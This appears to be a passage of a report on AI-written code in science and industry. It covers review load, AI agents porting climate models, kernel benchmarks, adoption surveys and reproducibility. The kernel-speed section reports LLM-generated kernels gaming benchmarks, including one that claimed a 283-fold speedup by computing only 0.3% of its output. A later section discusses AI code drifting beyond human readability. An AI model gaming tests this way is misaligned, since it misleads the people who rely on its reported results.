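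*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that the amount of code from the typical regular contributor rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% on the others. Multiplying the growth in code by these rates gives a rough estimate that the total number of comments was between about the same as before and 30% higher. We would expect this if people had about as much time for review as before and almost three times as much code to look at.

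Some mistakes get through. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a flaw that Copilot introduced into hysteria2, an open-source project, which could have let an attacker run commands. Copilot also helped with the later change that removed it. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change as well. When the company tested this on its past code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. At Google, engineers still approve AI-generated code, so a person remains responsible for it.

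This helps explain why AI can write a large share of new code without raising output much. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI raised American developers' output by only 3.6% when it was writing 29% of their functions. In a trial by the research group METR that EconoTimes also describes, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Newer tools are much better, and METR's follow-up in February 2026 found tentative signs of faster work.

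Daniotti and colleagues measured gains only among experienced programmers, even though they used AI for less of their code (27%) than less experienced programmers did (37%). This may be because experienced programmers are better at spotting AI's mistakes.

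## Do machines now write code for scientific supercomputers?

Coding agents can write code for scientific supercomputers. In 2026 they translated large parts of two climate models so that the models could run on new supercomputers, while people directed the work and checked it closely. Nobody appears to have measured what share of new supercomputer code is written by machines, so the evidence comes from individual projects, benchmarks and surveys of scientists.

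### What two national laboratories found

Oak Ridge tested Codex, an early LLM, on this work in April 2023. Godoy, Valero-Lara and colleagues used Copilot to ask Codex for six standard kernels in C++, Fortran, Python and Julia (*Evaluation of OpenAI Codex for HPC Parallel Programming Models Kernel Generation*, 2023). The easiest kernel multiplies a list of numbers by a constant and adds a second list. The hardest, conjugate gradients, solves a large system of equations by repeatedly improving a guess.

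They scored each set of up to ten suggestions from 0 (no correct program) to 1 (a single, completely correct suggestion). No set scored 1, and the average was around 0.25, the score for when Codex produced a correct program but mixed up different programming systems.

Codex tended to do best where it had plenty of public code to learn from. On matrix multiplication in C++, it scored 0.75 with CUDA, NVIDIA's long-established system for programming its GPUs. It scored 0 with both HIP, AMD's counterpart, and Kokkos, a C++ library that lets one program run on many kinds of chip. Small changes to the request could also lower its score. Adding the word "function" to the CUDA request cut the score from 0.75 to 0.

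In *Using generative AI for scientific coding*, Argonne National Laboratory, also a Department of Energy laboratory, summarises a July 2025 webinar in which two of its researchers described their experience. Anshu Dubey worked with an LLM on a new way for particles and a grid to exchange data in an astrophysics program. Akash Dhruv translated a particle-collision simulation from Fortran, a 1950s language that many scientific programs still use, into C++ for GPUs. The first translated snippets had correct syntax but didn't meet the researchers' needs, so they tried giving the LLM conversion rules and small examples. They concluded that LLMs were not yet reliable enough to work alone.

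### How an agent translated a climate model

A year later Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026), in *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*, gave Claude Code a much larger job of the same kind. NICAM, a Japanese model of the global atmosphere, already ran on NVIDIA GPUs in Fortran. They wanted a C++ version built on Kokkos that would run on AMD's chips as well. The work went as follows:

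1. The researchers wrote a short document with the goal and constraints. Claude Code read the Fortran, asked them to settle three design choices and proposed a plan, which began with the motion of dry air and left clouds, radiation and other physics for later.
2. Claude Code translated one module at a time. It tested each routine on inputs recorded from the Fortran model, and the outputs normally had to match to within one part in ten trillion. It then reran all the earlier tests.
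3. The researchers compared short runs of the whole model with the Fortran version and reviewed the structure of the code before they approved the next module.
4. Once the model was complete, they ran both versions 100 times for ten simulated days, with tiny random changes to the starting temperatures.

The last step was necessary because weather is chaotic, so even two correct versions drift apart. For each of 59 quantities, such as energy totals, they calculated

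z = (x − m) / s

where x is the value in one run of the new model, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the Fortran runs. If the translation had changed the physics, the new model's z-scores should have strayed further from zero than the Fortran model's own. In both versions, 95.3% of the scores lay between −2 and 2. This is good evidence for those quantities over ten days, though an error that takes months to build up could still escape.

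The short runs caught a mistake that the routine tests had missed. Claude Code had left out the calculation of surface temperature at the start of the full model. The routine tests didn't need that calculation because they used the surface temperature from the Fortran recordings. The researchers noticed the mistake because the radiation reaching the ground was consistently wrong.

In a test of 120 steps, the Fortran version took 81 seconds on an NVIDIA chip. The new version took 47.3 seconds on the same chip and 52.6 seconds on an AMD chip. Part of the speedup came from removing the old program's unnecessary copying of data.

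Claude Code wrote all of the new model code, about 35,000 lines. At list prices, the AI use would have cost about $5,600, including some use for data analysis. The researchers did not record their own hours, but they sent 797 instructions over 23 working days. The agent produced code faster than they could inspect it.

Earlier in 2026, Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues used Claude Code to translate FESOM2, an ocean model with about 74,000 lines of core Fortran (*An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, 2026). They forbade the agent to improve anything, because a previous attempt had failed after many small "improvements" piled up. Even so, the new program at one point contained 10^−9 where the original had 0.1. Short tests missed the error, and in realistic runs the simulated Arctic Ocean became unstable after about 110 days.

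These projects show that an agent can write production-scale scientific code, but they are far from what Billings and colleagues imagined. The Fortran program already specified nearly everything the new one should do, and the researchers could compare the two at every step. Dubey's work on a new algorithm is closer to what they imagined, and she found that writing a clear request required careful thought about the code's design.

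### How fast is the code?

LLMs find it much easier to write a working kernel than a faster one. Cui, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *HPC-Bench*, a benchmark with a co-author from Oak Ridge, gave three LLMs from 2025 working kernels to speed up, without letting them run their code and correct it. Each LLM made ten attempts per kernel. If c of the ten are correct and fast enough, the chance that a random three include at least one of them is

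1 − C(10 − c, 3) / C(10, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n. Two good attempts in ten, for example, give a 53% chance. On ordinary processors, the best LLM averaged 72% for code at least as fast as the original but only 17% for code 1.5 times as fast. On GPUs, the three LLMs fell from 45–54% to about 10%.

Systems that test and revise their code can do better. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used one to move two functions of Geant4, a particle-physics simulator, from ordinary processors to GPUs. The functions ran about 14 and 24 times as fast, and one beat an expert's GPU version by 14.9%. The whole simulator would speed up less, since these are only two of its functions.

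Much of the other work concerns kernels for AI itself. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent wrote versions of FlashAttention, a heavily optimised routine inside LLMs, that were on average 10% faster than the best available on one generation of NVIDIA GPU and 7% faster on another. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, won one track of a kernel-writing contest at the 2026 MLSys conference with no human-written kernel code. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Fable made one workload 18.71 times as fast as a baseline written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

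Such speedups depend heavily on what the code is compared with and how it is checked. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times when the researchers let PyTorch use faster, less precise arithmetic and added hidden tests. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found a kernel that had scored 283 times the normal speed by writing only 0.3% of its output. They could verify speedups on 22 of 56 problems. They also found that the kernels an LLM could replace took up 8.9% to 58.2% of the running time in real AI workloads. At 8.9%, even infinitely fast kernels would make the whole program only about 10% faster.

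### Did varied hardware drive the technology?

Machine-generated code developed without needing demand from mixed hardware, because general-purpose LLMs, trained on public text and code and sold to ordinary programmers, turned out to work on scientific code too. Codex, an early LLM, was poor with the tools that mixed machines need, but it should have been good with them if supercomputing had driven the development.

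A more recent experiment supports this. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) start from the same concern raised in the Oak Ridge paper, that chips are changing too fast for people to keep compilers up to date. They had LLMs translate kernels from Triton, a language for GPU programming, directly into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level code. On matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 73% of the speed of Triton's own compiler. GPT-6 Astra was the first to match it, an improvement that came from a better general-purpose model rather than a greater need.

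Varied hardware did give scientists a reason to use LLMs. Both climate teams wanted one program for NVIDIA and AMD chips, and moving the finished ocean model to an AMD supercomputer took less than a day. Kokkos, a tool people wrote to hide the differences between chips, made much of this possible. Using such a tool is close to the alternative that Härtig and colleagues proposed. The agents made it easier to adopt the tool, rather than writing a separate program for each chip.

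Sharing one program across chips can reduce performance. When the NICAM team reused settings chosen for NVIDIA on the AMD chip, the kernels ran at about 70% of their NVIDIA performance, after adjusting for memory bandwidth. A person or an AI agent still has to tune the program for each chip.

Billings and colleagues also asked whether AI could learn to use a new hardware component without human instruction. GPT-6 Astra used features specific to three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, but it could consult NVIDIA's documentation.

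### Did scientists adopt it quickly?

Adoption was quick by the standards of scientific computing, but uneven. In July and August 2025, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who program, mostly at American universities, for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025). The most common answer was that they "sometimes" used AI for research programming. Roughly equal numbers fell on either side, with one group using it most of the time or always and the other having never tried it or having stopped. The survey came only four years after Copilot appeared, whereas Vetter and colleagues had described scientists experimenting with a new method for a decade before committing to it.

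The survey also supports the paper's reason for expecting quick adoption fairly well. Less experienced programmers used AI more, and 64% of users named ChatGPT as their main tool, which they can use without learning a new programming language. Only nine of 609 users named Claude Code, so the survey mostly predates agents. It is also weak evidence about supercomputing, since only 21 respondents worked at national laboratories.

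*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 43.2% of researchers at two large German organisations used AI to write code. In another survey, about four in five research software engineers, who build scientific software professionally, used AI at work. The evidence on agents is mainly case studies. OpenAI, which sells a coding agent, published some in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a July 2026 report on scientists who modernised software for genomics and other fields.

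Checking has not kept up with the use of AI to write scientific code. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty analysed 527 scientists' descriptions of how they had used AI on a particular task. Just over half mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. Some may have done more than they wrote down, but the checks they described are much less thorough than the months of comparison behind a climate model.

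### Will machines write in languages of their own?

Billings and colleagues cited a 2017 news article about Facebook chatbots as their evidence for "native" machine languages. In the underlying study, Facebook researchers trained chatbots to negotiate over books, hats and balls, first by imitating people and then by bargaining with each other. When both chatbots learned from the bargaining, they drifted into repetitive phrases that didn't make sense in English. The researchers prevented this by letting only one chatbot learn at this stage.

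The result showed that chatbots can stop using normal English if training rewards them only for getting a good deal. Billings and colleagues claimed that the new phrases were more efficient, which the result did not show. The chatbots also did not write programs.

LLMs have so far written code in the languages that people use, such as Python and C++, rather than in a new machine language, which would have no public code for them to learn from. Koldunov and colleagues translated their ocean model into C before moving to Kokkos, partly because LLMs handle C better than Fortran, which has less public code.

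Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, expects this to change. In *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), an essay posted by MIT's computer science laboratory, he compares programming with chess and Go. Programs for those games first imitated people, then improved by playing against themselves until even grandmasters struggled to explain the programs' moves. He expects LLMs trained to optimise code to find shortcuts that "work well and read terribly". People would then test programs from the outside, as scientists study natural objects, and ask an AI to make any changes.

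There are early signs of this trade-off. Claude Code merged some of NICAM's calculations into larger kernels, which roughly halved their running time but made them harder to review. GPT-6 Astra's PTX contained more than 100 kinds of instruction that Triton's compiler had not used, and its best kernel was 3.34 times as fast. But PTX is a documented language that NVIDIA's engineers designed, so GPT-6 Astra was writing at a lower level, not in a new language.

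The comparison with chess is weaker for science. A chess program learns from a clear result, but nobody knows the correct climate in 2080, and a scientific program can pass every available test for the wrong reasons. Automatic checking is also limited. When Costa and colleagues restricted GPT-6 Astra to instructions that an existing checker could handle, the speed advantage disappeared. Companies already train LLMs to pass tests as well as to imitate people, and the code is still mostly readable. Shavit may be right in the long run, but scientists would need much better ways to check code before they could safely stop reading it.

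### Can other scientists repeat the results?

Billings and colleagues hoped MGC would help with reproducibility. A scientist would describe a calculation at a high level, and a machine would write a suitable program for whatever hardware was available. The numbers might differ slightly, but the scientific result would be at least as good.

The climate projects support part of this. On ordinary processors, the Kokkos version of the ocean model matched the C version bit for bit over a simulated year. On GPUs, which add numbers in a different order, the results were very close. The agent also built and maintained much of the testing software, a tedious job that people often skip.

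In those projects, however, the same source code ran on every machine. Billings and colleagues wanted scientists to keep the description and let a machine write the program again, which is riskier. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) gave one LLM the same kernel 20 times under identical conditions. It used four different algorithms, and the results ran at between half and 100 times the baseline's speed. With the LLM's deliberate randomness turned off, they still ranged from 1.8 to 11 times the baseline's speed.

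Two correct algorithms may round numbers differently or fail on different unusual inputs, and a company may withdraw the LLM that wrote the original code. Scientists who want others to repeat their results therefore still need to publish the generated code and its tests, along with the request they gave the LLM.
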